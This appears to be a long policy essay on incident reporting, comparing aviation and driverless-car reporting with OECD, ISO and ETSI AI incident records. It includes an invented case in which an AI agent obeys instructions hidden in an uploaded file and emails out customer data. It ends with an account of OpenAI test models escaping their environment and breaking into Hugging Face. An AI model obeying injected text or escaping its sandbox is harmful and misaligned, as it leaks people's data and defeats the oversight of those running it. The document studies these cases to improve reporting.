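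The analysts choose some reports for closer study and may telephone the pilot to clear up a detail. They then return the top strip of the form, which has the pilot's name, address and filing date, and delete those details from their computers. A coded version without names enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA can't order anyone to act on its alerts, but people often act on them anyway. In 2023 an alert about a confusing taxiway at Los Angeles airport led the airport to promise a larger painted "X", closer to the runway edge. NASA has sent 7,436 alerts since 1976.

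The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, compared with about 400 per month in its early days. Reporting is voluntary, so the growth may mean that crews trust the system more or that filing has become easier. It doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous.

The database is a good example of what Star and Griesemer call a repository, because its users didn't have to agree on what made an event serious. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA's staff ran 58 searches for the FAA, 43 for airlines, 34 for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and 12 for the media. For example, the NTSB asked about aircraft on the ground at New York's Kennedy airport, and CBS News asked about hazardous materials.

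### What the pilot gets, and when the protection ends

The FAA regards a report to NASA as "indicative of a constructive attitude". If it learns of the descent another way, such as from radar data, it may still rule that the pilot broke a regulation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The pilot needs the returned strip to prove that the report went in on time.

To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must file a report within ten days and must not have broken the rule deliberately. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that show the pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years can't use it. Under a separate promise of confidentiality, the FAA may not ask NASA for information that might identify anyone involved, and NASA may not provide it.

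### How competing airlines pool their flight data

Pilots can only report what they noticed. Aircraft also record their speed, altitude and control settings throughout a flight, and many airlines routinely search these recordings for signs of trouble, such as overly fast approaches. But a single airline may have too few flights into an airport to tell whether a problem there affects only its own flights or other airlines' as well.

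In 2007 the FAA and the aviation industry set up a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. The airlines' data goes to MITRE, which also runs the CVE list of software vulnerabilities. MITRE acts as a *trusted third party*, a body that receives reports, removes identities and shares the lessons, but can't punish the reporter. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches with the group average, but it can't look up a named competitor. Federal rules also prevent the FAA from using data from an approved flight-recording programme to punish the airline or its crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

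Each airline thus gets a comparison it couldn't make alone, without giving its rivals anything to use in their advertising. Airlines probably also cooperate because a crash at one airline makes passengers nervous about flying with the others.

Hiding identities would be harder in AI than in aviation because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while dozens of airlines fly similar aircraft on millions of flights. A description of an unusual AI agent could identify its developer even if the report doesn't name the company.

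### The crash-reporting order of 2021

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, made reporting compulsory. On 29 June 2021 it issued an order to 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises, and automated driving, in which the car drives itself under at least some conditions.

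A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. Under the version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts.

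Under this last rule, a company whose cars automatically send it crash data will have to report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, because it will hear of more. The totals therefore partly measure how closely each company watches its cars.

On the form, the company enters the vehicle's identification number, the place and time, the speed and movement before the crash, the damage, the air bags and the worst alleged injury. It must state whether the system was on, how it learned of the crash and what data exists. It must also give the system's version and state whether the car was within the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the maker designed it. Finally, the company writes a narrative of what happened.

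NHTSA has changed the deadlines twice. The August 2021 amendment made no substantive changes, and the 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

| | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved** | 1 day, with an update after 10 days | 1 day, with an update after 10 days | 5 days; the crash must involve a vehicle striking the pedestrian or cyclist |
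| **Air bag or tow-away only** | 1 day, with an update after 10 days | 5 days | 5 days; a tow-away counts only for automated driving |
| **Other crashes of automated driving systems** | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, but most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the car no longer count |

According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency made the latest changes because its staff often took several days to follow up a one-day report, and companies usually contacted it directly about the most notable crashes anyway. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the decision to exempt crashes in which a driver-assistance car is towed but nobody goes to hospital and no air bag deploys.

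The latest version also lets one company report on behalf of others. A crash may involve a carmaker, a software developer and an operator, and earlier versions could require a report from each. According to NHTSA, the duplicates had little value for investigators and "sometimes even promoted confusion". But a second account can expose an omission in the first, which is a reason to combine the accounts in one record, as NASA's analysts do. NHTSA has kept some of this benefit by still requiring a report from any company that has materially different information.

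NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and estimates that each takes two hours. In 2026 it asked for comments on renewing the programme, received 14, and kept the order as it was. The current version runs until April 2028.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

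Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had handled the crash. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Cruise told journalists that a human driver had caused the collision and that its own car had braked hard. The clip it showed them ended before the dragging.

In video calls with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise's staff played footage but did not mention the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, they meant to show the full video and let the officials draw their own conclusions, but a poor internet connection probably made it hard to see. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise spoke to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, only by telephone, and again did not mention the dragging.

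Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. The 2023 version of the order required the company to send NHTSA a report within one day and an update within ten, and Cruise left the dragging out of both.

The DMV learned of the omission when another government agency told it that the car had moved again after stopping. It asked Cruise for the complete video and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The Public Utilities Commission didn't get the full video until 19 October.

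Cruise paid the commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. These sums are tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

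Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but didn't conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the regulators. For anyone designing a shared record, the motive matters less than how easily the omission went unnoticed. A report can leave out the most important fact even when every statement in it is true. Each agency had its own briefing and paperwork, and the omission showed only when someone compared two accounts of the same crash.

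### Tesla's redacted narratives

Companies can also give NHTSA details that are withheld from the public. Under the order, a company may claim that three answers are confidential business information: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company ticks a box and brackets the sensitive words, which are replaced by a redaction notice in the public version. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific words that need protection.

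Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reports that Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, openly campaigns against the practice. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, which cover nearly 4,000 crashes, so most of this public record lacks a narrative. The former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings told Congress in 2023 that the redactions seemed to go beyond business secrets, according to Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS crash reports all contain same 47 words*.

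Tesla defended its redactions when the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing data. It mainly argued that competitors could use the data to assess how well its technology works, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla cries competitive harm over self-driving crash data disclosure*. Eddie Gates, a Tesla manager, told the court that rivals could "ascertain the strength and weaknesses of Tesla's features" and improve their own. The newspaper's lawyers replied that drivers can already see on the car's screen which version of the technology they have, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla fights to keep crash info secret, cites competition, not just embarrassment*.

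The judge mostly agreed with Tesla, ruling that narratives and version data may stay secret because disclosing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). But NHTSA had not shown that disclosing whether cars were within their operational design domain would do any harm. The narratives are valuable to both safety researchers and competitors because they show where a system fails.

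### What the stories added

In May 2026, about a month after the ruling, Tesla published the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported for its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. It had been the only operator of automated cars to redact all of its narratives, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Readers can now see what the narratives add to the report fields that were already public.

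Readers could already have guessed some of what the narratives describe, because the Tesla's speed was zero in six of the 17 crashes, which suggests that something else ran into it. The narratives confirm this, describing collisions with vehicles including a city bus, a pedicab and a motor scooter. They also describe the system hitting a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole.

In July 2025 a remote human operator drove a robotaxi into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 a remote operator drove another into a construction barricade at 9 mph. According to the published narratives, each car had stopped and its safety monitor had asked for help before the operator took over. Both reports list the automated system as engaged, so a researcher who had only the reports' data fields would have counted the crashes as software failures. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the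 slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also singles out these two crashes.

Electrek concluded that most of the 17 crashes were not the software's fault and that Tesla had damaged its own reputation by hiding the details. A redaction is therefore weak evidence that a company has something serious to hide, since its legal department may redact details routinely.

The narratives of newer robotaxi crashes are public too. In The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a report from Dallas in September 2026 describes a collision with an "other fixed object". According to the narrative, the car had driven over a pothole. "Other fixed object" is one of Star's residual categories, and readers need the narrative to learn what it covers here.

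### What outsiders can learn without the story

Tesla's driver-assistance crash narratives are still secret. The company reported a record 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Electrek has been trying to identify the fatal crashes Tesla reports. It converts the time on the form to local time, looks for a crash in the news with the same city, vehicle and outcome, and checks that no other crash that month fits. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine.

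The open fields contained details missing from news coverage. In Moraine, Ohio, news outlets had reported only that "a sedan" killed a motorcyclist, but Tesla's report shows that it was a Model X with driver assistance on. In Clute, Texas, where a young man died after leaving the road, the form gives a speed of 104 mph, which had not appeared anywhere else in public.

But the fields don't show why a crash happened. In Lake Mary, Florida, and again in Mesa, Arizona, another vehicle hit a stationary Model 3 from behind in a live traffic lane, and the Model 3's driver died. In both cases Tesla reported that driver assistance was on and the speed was zero. The software may have stopped the car, or the driver may have fallen ill. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that Tesla redacted the reasons. Two such cases suggest a pattern worth investigating,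 but outsiders don't have the information to do so.

People outside the companies can't compare the safety of different companies' cars, because the reports don't include the distance each company's cars drove with the system on. Electrek acknowledges that Tesla's cars probably drive the most. Without software versions, outsiders also can't tell whether an update made the cars safer or more dangerous. Matching reports to news stories works best for fatal crashes, which get local coverage, so it leaves out the thousands of less serious ones.

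Outsiders also can't be sure that the list is complete. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked Tesla to explain more than 100 reports that seemed to have arrived late, in many cases months after the crash. It also asked what Tesla meant by "Internal Data Process Review", which some of these reports gave as the source from which Tesla learned of the crash. NHTSA also had information about customers' claims involving crashes that Tesla may never have reported. Tesla answered, but its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the answers secret. According to Electrek, the investigation was still open in October 2026.

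Even NHTSA needs more information than the reporting form provides. In March 2026, it asked Tesla for further data on eight crashes that the company had already reported. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) also covers that additional data. A regulator with legal powers can keep requesting information until it understands a crash, while researchers and rival engineers have only the public version of the report.

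### The two systems and the four conditions

The museum and radar laboratory examples suggested four conditions for a shared record: contributing is easy, each party gets something it values, others can inspect the record, and someone maintains it.

The two systems differ little in how easy it is to file a report. Two hours per crash is a small burden for a carmaker, and NHTSA's form is probably simpler than many insurance claims. Yet Cruise and Tesla both ran into trouble over their reports, which suggests that the time a form takes is not what deters companies from reporting.

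The two systems reward reporting very differently. A pilot who reports is protected from a fine or suspension, and an airline that pools its data can compare itself with the rest of the industry. A carmaker that reports a crash avoids a penalty of up to $27,874 a day but otherwise gets only unwelcome attention, so it has an incentive to report what the order requires and no more.

Aviation reports seem harder to inspect than driverless-car crash reports, since NASA destroys the originals and nobody can check them afterwards. The aviation system works anyway, probably because so many reports concern something that is still there. The staff at Los Angeles airport could walk out and look at the taxiway without trusting the pilot or even knowing who it was. A report that an AI agent used a borrowed password gives outsiders nothing comparable to look at, so destroying the evidence behind it would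 do much more harm.

NASA's analysts also maintain their record themselves by clarifying details, combining accounts and checking the coding. NHTSA leaves most of this work to the companies, which usually have the most to lose from a correction. A company has to update a serious crash report only when it learns something materially new about certain fields. NHTSA expects such updates for 9% of driver-assistance crashes and 4% of automated-driving crashes.

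### Voluntary reports are only half of aviation's system

NASA's voluntary reporting system operates alongside compulsory investigations, so its example doesn't show that AI needs only a voluntary scheme. The system excludes accidents because the NTSB investigates them, with legal powers to examine wreckage, flight recorders and company files. People in aviation know that if a near miss becomes a crash, investigators will probably reconstruct it whether or not anyone confesses. Nobody has tried keeping the voluntary reports while abolishing the investigators, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributes to aviation's safety record.

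CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses this combination as a model in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It proposes mandatory reports for certain AI incidents, voluntary reports for others, a channel for the public and an independent agency to investigate the most significant cases. It warns that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

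Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine industries and found that systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability. People don't volunteer reports to an office that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes, and count at least eight voluntary programmes at the FAA alone, for different groups of employees. NHTSA's order serves accountability, because the agency uses the reports to look for defects that may require a recall.

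Several overlapping reporting systems can also record incidents that a single one would miss. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7%.

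The two systems also differ in who reports, and no choice of form would change that. NASA's reports come from individuals, while driverless-car crash reports come from companies. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove most of that fear with a waiver. A company also fears losing customers, being sued and giving competitors an advantage. The safe harbours that some people propose for AI developers could protect them from a regulator's fine, but could not stop competitors from using the reports to win customers.

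A pilot also has little control over who else reports. The co-pilot, the controller and the crew of the other aircraft may have seen the same near miss, and any of them can write to NASA without asking the airline. The closest equivalent in AI would be to let individual engineers report to a third party, instead of relying only on their employers. That might work when many people know about an incident, as more than 100 did at Cruise. If only one small team has seen the logs, the employer can easily guess who wrote the report, even if the third party removes the names.

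## The standard AI incident record: OECD, ISO and ETSI

The organisations working on a standard AI incident record have focused on what a report should contain and said little about who must write it. The OECD published a list of 29 data elements in February 2025. ISO is turning that list into an international standard, which it aims to finish in 2027. ETSI, a European standards body, published its own version in March 2026.

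### The OECD's 29 elements

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard".

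Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, took 88 fields from four existing systems. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor both collect AI incidents. The other two are an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an international portal for product recalls. The OECD kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 that covered something the ten had missed.

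Anyone may report an incident, and only the seven elements in bold are mandatory.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| **Incident metadata** | **Title**; **description**; **how the AI system is related to the incident**; **who is submitting the report**; **supporting material**; date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisations that developed or deployed it |
| **Harm details** | **Severity**; **harm type**; quantity of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
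| **People and planet** | Who was affected; effects on human rights; AI principles involved |
| **Economic context** | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; how widely the system is deployed |
| **Data and input** | Link to the training data |
| **AI model** | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| **Task and output** | The system's task; its level of autonomy |
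| **Other** | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

The mandatory elements are a surprising choice if the aim is to help different groups recognise the same event. A reporter must judge how severe the incident was, what type of harm it caused and what part the AI played, which are the points on which a developer, a security team and a regulator are most likely to disagree. The reporter can leave out the date, the country, the name of the system and the companies involved. In the CVE list of software flaws, by contrast, a record must name a product but doesn't need a severity score.

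The OECD's choice makes sense for reports from the public. Someone harmed by a chatbot knows what happened to them but may not know which company's model the chatbot ran on. The supporting material, often a news article, may supply the missing facts, and software can compare the descriptions. Matching reports gets much harder when one leaves out names or when two similar events happen in the same week, and the 29 elements don't include an identifier that would show whether two reports describe the same event.

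Perset and colleagues don't expect every country to answer the same way. They write that studying the differences will help policymakers understand how people in different contexts perceive incidents. This is close to Star and Griesemer's view of cooperation, although the OECD doesn't use their terms.

### What ISO leaves out on purpose

In spring 2025 the OECD asked ISO's AI standards committee to turn the OECD framework into an international standard. The committee agreed, and work began that July. At a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST in May 2026, the project's editor, Michael Garris, presented the working draft of ISO/IEC 25870 in slides titled *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. The draft had 36 elements in five groups: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis, and "other". Incident information, which describes the harm, was the largest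 group. The drafters want to stay compatible with the OECD's list, but the elements may still change, since several more rounds of drafting remain before the target date of October 2027.

The ISO draft has already changed the OECD's definition. It defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. This covers what the OECD calls an incident and much of what it calls a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division elsewhere. For example, the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. A near miss could therefore be an incident under the ISO draft, a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and not reportable under EU law.

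Garris describes the draft's contents as a "minimally sufficient set of data elements". The draft does not specify when an organisation should report an event, who is responsible for reporting it, or who should receive the report. It also does not specify who should run a reporting system or how the system should work.

A standard limited to the contents of a report avoids conflicting with laws that already set different deadlines and thresholds. It can also supplement systems that people already use. The drafters have compared their standard with CVE, US and EU rules on medical devices, US consumer product reports, the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. A manufacturer that already reports a faulty medical device could add the fields about the AI system without changing where it sends the report. Grinnell's rules for collectors at the Berkeley museum worked partly because they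 had a similarly narrow scope.

But Grinnell's collectors knew where to send their specimens. Many disputes over CVE numbers and driverless-car reports were about matters that ISO leaves out, such as who may assign a number and how soon a company must report.

ISO's silence therefore lets more organisations use the record and moves the conflict to lawmakers, regulators and contracts. It probably belongs there, since ISO can't compel anyone to report. As a result, adopting the standard would not by itself produce any extra reports. CSET has published its own list of what a mandatory report should contain, and it wants its proposed investigative agency to uncover facts that are not apparent when the report is written.

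Some of the conflict will also remain in the form itself. The OECD's options for severity are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident", "disaster" and "other". Because "serious incident" is also the EU AI Act's term, a company's lawyer will worry about what the company admits by ticking it, and may well recommend "incident" instead. If ISO keeps these options for compatibility, the severity field will reflect legal caution as well as severity.

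### ETSI's directory and containers

ETSI began from a different problem. The people who run existing collections of AI incidents have no common way to find other collections or exchange data with them. ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), the first part of its specification TS 104 158, defines entries for a directory. Each entry has five required fields: the format version, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. Two optional fields cover access restrictions and any other information.

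A directory entry describes a place to look for information, such as a database, a technical standard or another directory, rather than an incident. A government could list a repository that only other governments may open. Anyone can copy a directory or start a new one, a design that ETSI took from Global CVE. The organisations in a directory need to agree on very little, and don't need a common definition of harm, but the result is closer to a list of sources than to a shared record.

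The shared record is in the second part, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026). A container is a set of fields, and this one has the OECD's 29 plus a version number. The version number and the OECD's seven mandatory elements are required. Most of the answer options also match the OECD's, with a few apparent slips, such as a severity list that omits "disaster" and includes "incident" twice.

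A more important difference is that the text of the specification lets reporters write their own answers in most multiple-choice fields, while the machine-readable version in the annex lists only the fixed options. Software that enforced those lists strictly would reject written-in answers, even though nobody had decided to exclude them, and reporters with an unusual incident would have to pick the least wrong option. ETSI can easily correct this in a later edition.

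A third part is to define the security container, which the first two parts only name. It is separate because of what ETSI calls a "basic bifurcation" between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security. ETSI also identifies three communities of users: third parties that collect incident reports, governments that run their own repositories, and companies that offer AI and deal with vulnerabilities and security. This puts developers in the same community as security teams, although the two often classify the same event differently. The three communities don't include the people harmed by an incident.

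*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article for the OECD by AI security researcher Kathrin Grosse and AI Incident Database founder Sean McGregor, explains the split. They say a security team needs to know how an attacker caused the event, how easily it could be repeated, how many people know the method and whether other products share the weak component. The team also has to consider secrecy, because publishing a little-known weakness before it is fixed helps attackers.

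None of this helps much with incidents that have no attacker, such as Alexa recommending a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old girl. Grosse and McGregor warn that security professionals may obscure what matters about such incidents if they demand detailed attack documentation. They suggest either leaving security incidents out of the common record or adding fields that only security incidents need. ETSI's separate container resembles the second option.

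In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor advises governments to collect security incidents first, because they have decades of practice with security data and would meet less political resistance. That would be a practical start, but a form designed for intrusions could become the standard for other AI incidents. McGregor asks governments to label such data explicitly as AI security-incident data, which should at least make it harder to mistake the collection for a record of all AI harm.

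A common container with a specialised one attached fits Star and Griesemer's description of a boundary object well, provided that everyone who fills in the security fields also fills in the common ones and that both sets have the same identifier. ETSI defines an identifier for AI incidents in the first part of its specification, but the common container has no field for it. Without that field, a safety researcher and a security team could each hold a record of the same event and have no dependable way of finding out, so there would be two objects instead of one shared one.

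Someone must also decide which container an incident belongs in. Grosse and McGregor write that all security incidents are harm events, but not all harm events are security incidents. The first claim is doubtful, since most security teams would record an intrusion they stopped before it did harm. But they are surely right that it is often unclear at first whether an incident reveals a vulnerability, and that reporters need a clear way to move a case from safety to security.

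### One incident, filled in three ways

In an invented case, a furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent runs on another company's model and can read uploaded files, look up orders and send email. On 20 February someone uploads a "receipt" containing hidden instructions to send customer records to an outside address. On 3 March the agent opens the file while handling a refund, follows the instructions and sends out the names, addresses and purchases of 2,300 customers. The shop notices two days later. Nobody knows whether the recipient has read the email.

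This kind of attack is called a *prompt injection*: someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. The table shows how the model's developer, the shop's security team and a European regulator might fill in ten fields in ETSI's common container. The fixed options come from ETSI's lists, and "other" marks an answer that the reporter had to write in.

| Field | Developer | Security team | Regulator | Result |
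|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisations involved** | Developer and shop | Developer and shop | Developer and shop | Match |
| **Quantity of harm** | 2,300 customers | 2,300 customers | 2,300 customers | Match |
| **Unintended or wrongful use** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Match |
| **Action taken** | Prevention: retrains the model | Ceasing: turns off the agent's email | Remediation: has the shop warn customers | Compatible |
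| **Date of first occurrence** | 3 March | 20 February | 3 March | Conflict |
| **AI's relation to the incident** | Contributing factor | Other: "channel for an attack" | Direct cause | Conflict, one "other" |
| **Severity** | Hazard | Other: "critical" | Serious incident | Conflict, one "other" |
| **Harm type** | Reputational | Other: "loss of confidentiality" | Human or fundamental rights | Different, one "other" |
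| **Link to the AI model** | No | Yes: it obeys text in files | Not yet known | Conflict |
| **Autonomy level** | Medium: a human supervises | High: no human involved | High: no human involved | Conflict |

All three "other" answers come from the security team. An invented case can't show how often this would happen, but the harm types illustrate the difficulty. ETSI offers physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental and rights-related harm, along with harm to the public interest and to critical infrastructure. It has no option for a loss of privacy or a breach of confidential data, probably the most familiar harm in computer security. "Privacy" and "digital security" are choices in a separate field for the AI principles involved, but that field is optional.

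Some of the differing answers in the table are compatible. The leak may have damaged the shop's reputation, exposed confidential data and violated the customers' rights, and the harm field accepts several answers. Both dates are also correct, because the security team counts from when the file was planted and the others count from the leak. A form with more than one date field could record both. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has separate fields for when an incident started, was detected and ended, and reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

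Whether the incident is linked to the model is harder to settle, because money depends on the answer. If the developer ticks the box, the shop's lawyers will quote the answer. If the shop's security team leaves it empty, the shop appears to accept that it gave the agent too much access. The regulator doesn't know yet whether there is a link, and an empty box could mean either "unknown" or "no".

The three parties also judge severity by different tests. The developer chooses "hazard" because nobody is known to have misused the data. The security team uses its own scale, on which any leak of this size is critical. The regulator thinks the shop has broken data protection law, and under the EU AI Act, an infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights can make an event a serious incident. The leak still may not have been reportable under the Act's general rule, which covers providers of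 high-risk AI systems, because a customer-service agent may not count as high-risk.

If a clerk merged the three reports, the combined severity entry could read "hazard, serious incident, other: critical", because reporters may choose more than one option. Readers could not tell who gave which answer, and anyone compiling statistics would have to discard the field or pick one value.

It would be better to keep three sets of answers under one identifier, as is done with severity scores under CVE numbers. The organisations, the system and the dates would form a common outline, and each judgement would be labelled with the name of whoever made it. Readers would learn something useful from seeing that the developer had chosen "hazard" and the regulator "serious incident". The identifier and the outline would have to be mandatory, but the OECD's list has no identifier and makes the outline optional.

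### How consistently people record incidents

Existing public databases give some idea of how a common record would fare in practice. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors review them. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor picks out incidents and hazards from reputable news outlets in real time. Both databases depend on the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such collections contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and too few harms that are slow or spread over many people.

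The number of entries in an incident database can differ greatly from the number of cases they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, which they estimated described two cases, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated described between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, three were tests of chatbots, and three summarised much larger problems, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. Entries therefore increased sixfold, while estimated cases increased at least five-thousandfold. Neither increase measures how much more dangerous chatbots became, because the number of users and the amount of press attention also changed.

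The databases are also hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, using data from May 2024, and found only six fields in common. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so any consistency it had may have depended heavily on their habits.

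In a companion paper, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the same researchers found that neither collection had a field for severity or for cause. They also objected to some entries. The AIAAIC Repository, for example, included smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, though no AI application had caused it. An environmental campaigner could reasonably want to keep that entry, and an engineer studying model failures to remove it.

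The AI Incident Database deals with such disagreements by hosting several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, editors have not applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so a researcher can compare two schemes on some incidents but can't use any of them to count all the incidents.

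People also disagree when they use the same scheme. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by the database's editors, discusses a scheme for classifying harm developed at CSET. They report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

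Annotators at a public database also have little to gain or lose from their answers. A developer, a security team and a regulator who fill in the same form after a real incident have more at stake, so they would probably disagree more.

### Harms that the severity scale misses

A scale can also fail when everyone applies it the same way. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tests them on ten cases. One criterion is whether the harm has reached level 4, "severe", on a five-level scale.

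The criteria worked well for sudden events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for two other cases. In one, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. In the other, OpenAI disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

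Neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm. The scale had no suitable descriptions for psychological distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no rule for adding categories together. Gomez and colleagues could escalate them only because another of their criteria let them group many small cases and judge the group as a whole. Ten cases are a small sample, and other assessors might have scored some of them differently, but the scale would lack those descriptions however many cases were assessed.

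The standard record shares part of this problem. Reporters can tick "psychological" as a harm type, which is better than writing it under "other", but they must still choose a severity. In the OECD's own monitor, as Perset and colleagues describe it, severity relates mostly to physical harm, so reporters have far more guidance for rating a broken leg than for rating a teenager's dependence on a chatbot.

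Adding categories will help only for a while. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods used before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Frequent revisions would keep the categories useful but make it harder to compare one year with the next.

Some harms also don't fit a record of events. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, has no clear start or end and no single location. Gomez and colleagues call such harms *standing conditions* and suggest treating them as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. An AI developer could likewise report when the share of users in distress rises well above its usual level. Regulators and developers would first have to agree on what counts as distress, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently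 measure overlapping but different things. Regulators would also need continuous data from users' conversations with the companies' chatbots, and Gomez and colleagues think developers have the least incentive of any group to report what those data show.

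## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as each party recorded it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI, a team of outside investigators and two public databases each recorded the breach differently.

### How the facts came out

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It told users that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its production infrastructure (the live systems that run the platform) and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

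Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. It thought they might be running on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. In either case, an attacker would have obtained a model and misused it. Hugging Face didn't consider the actual explanation, which was that a developer was testing its own models with some safeguards switched off.

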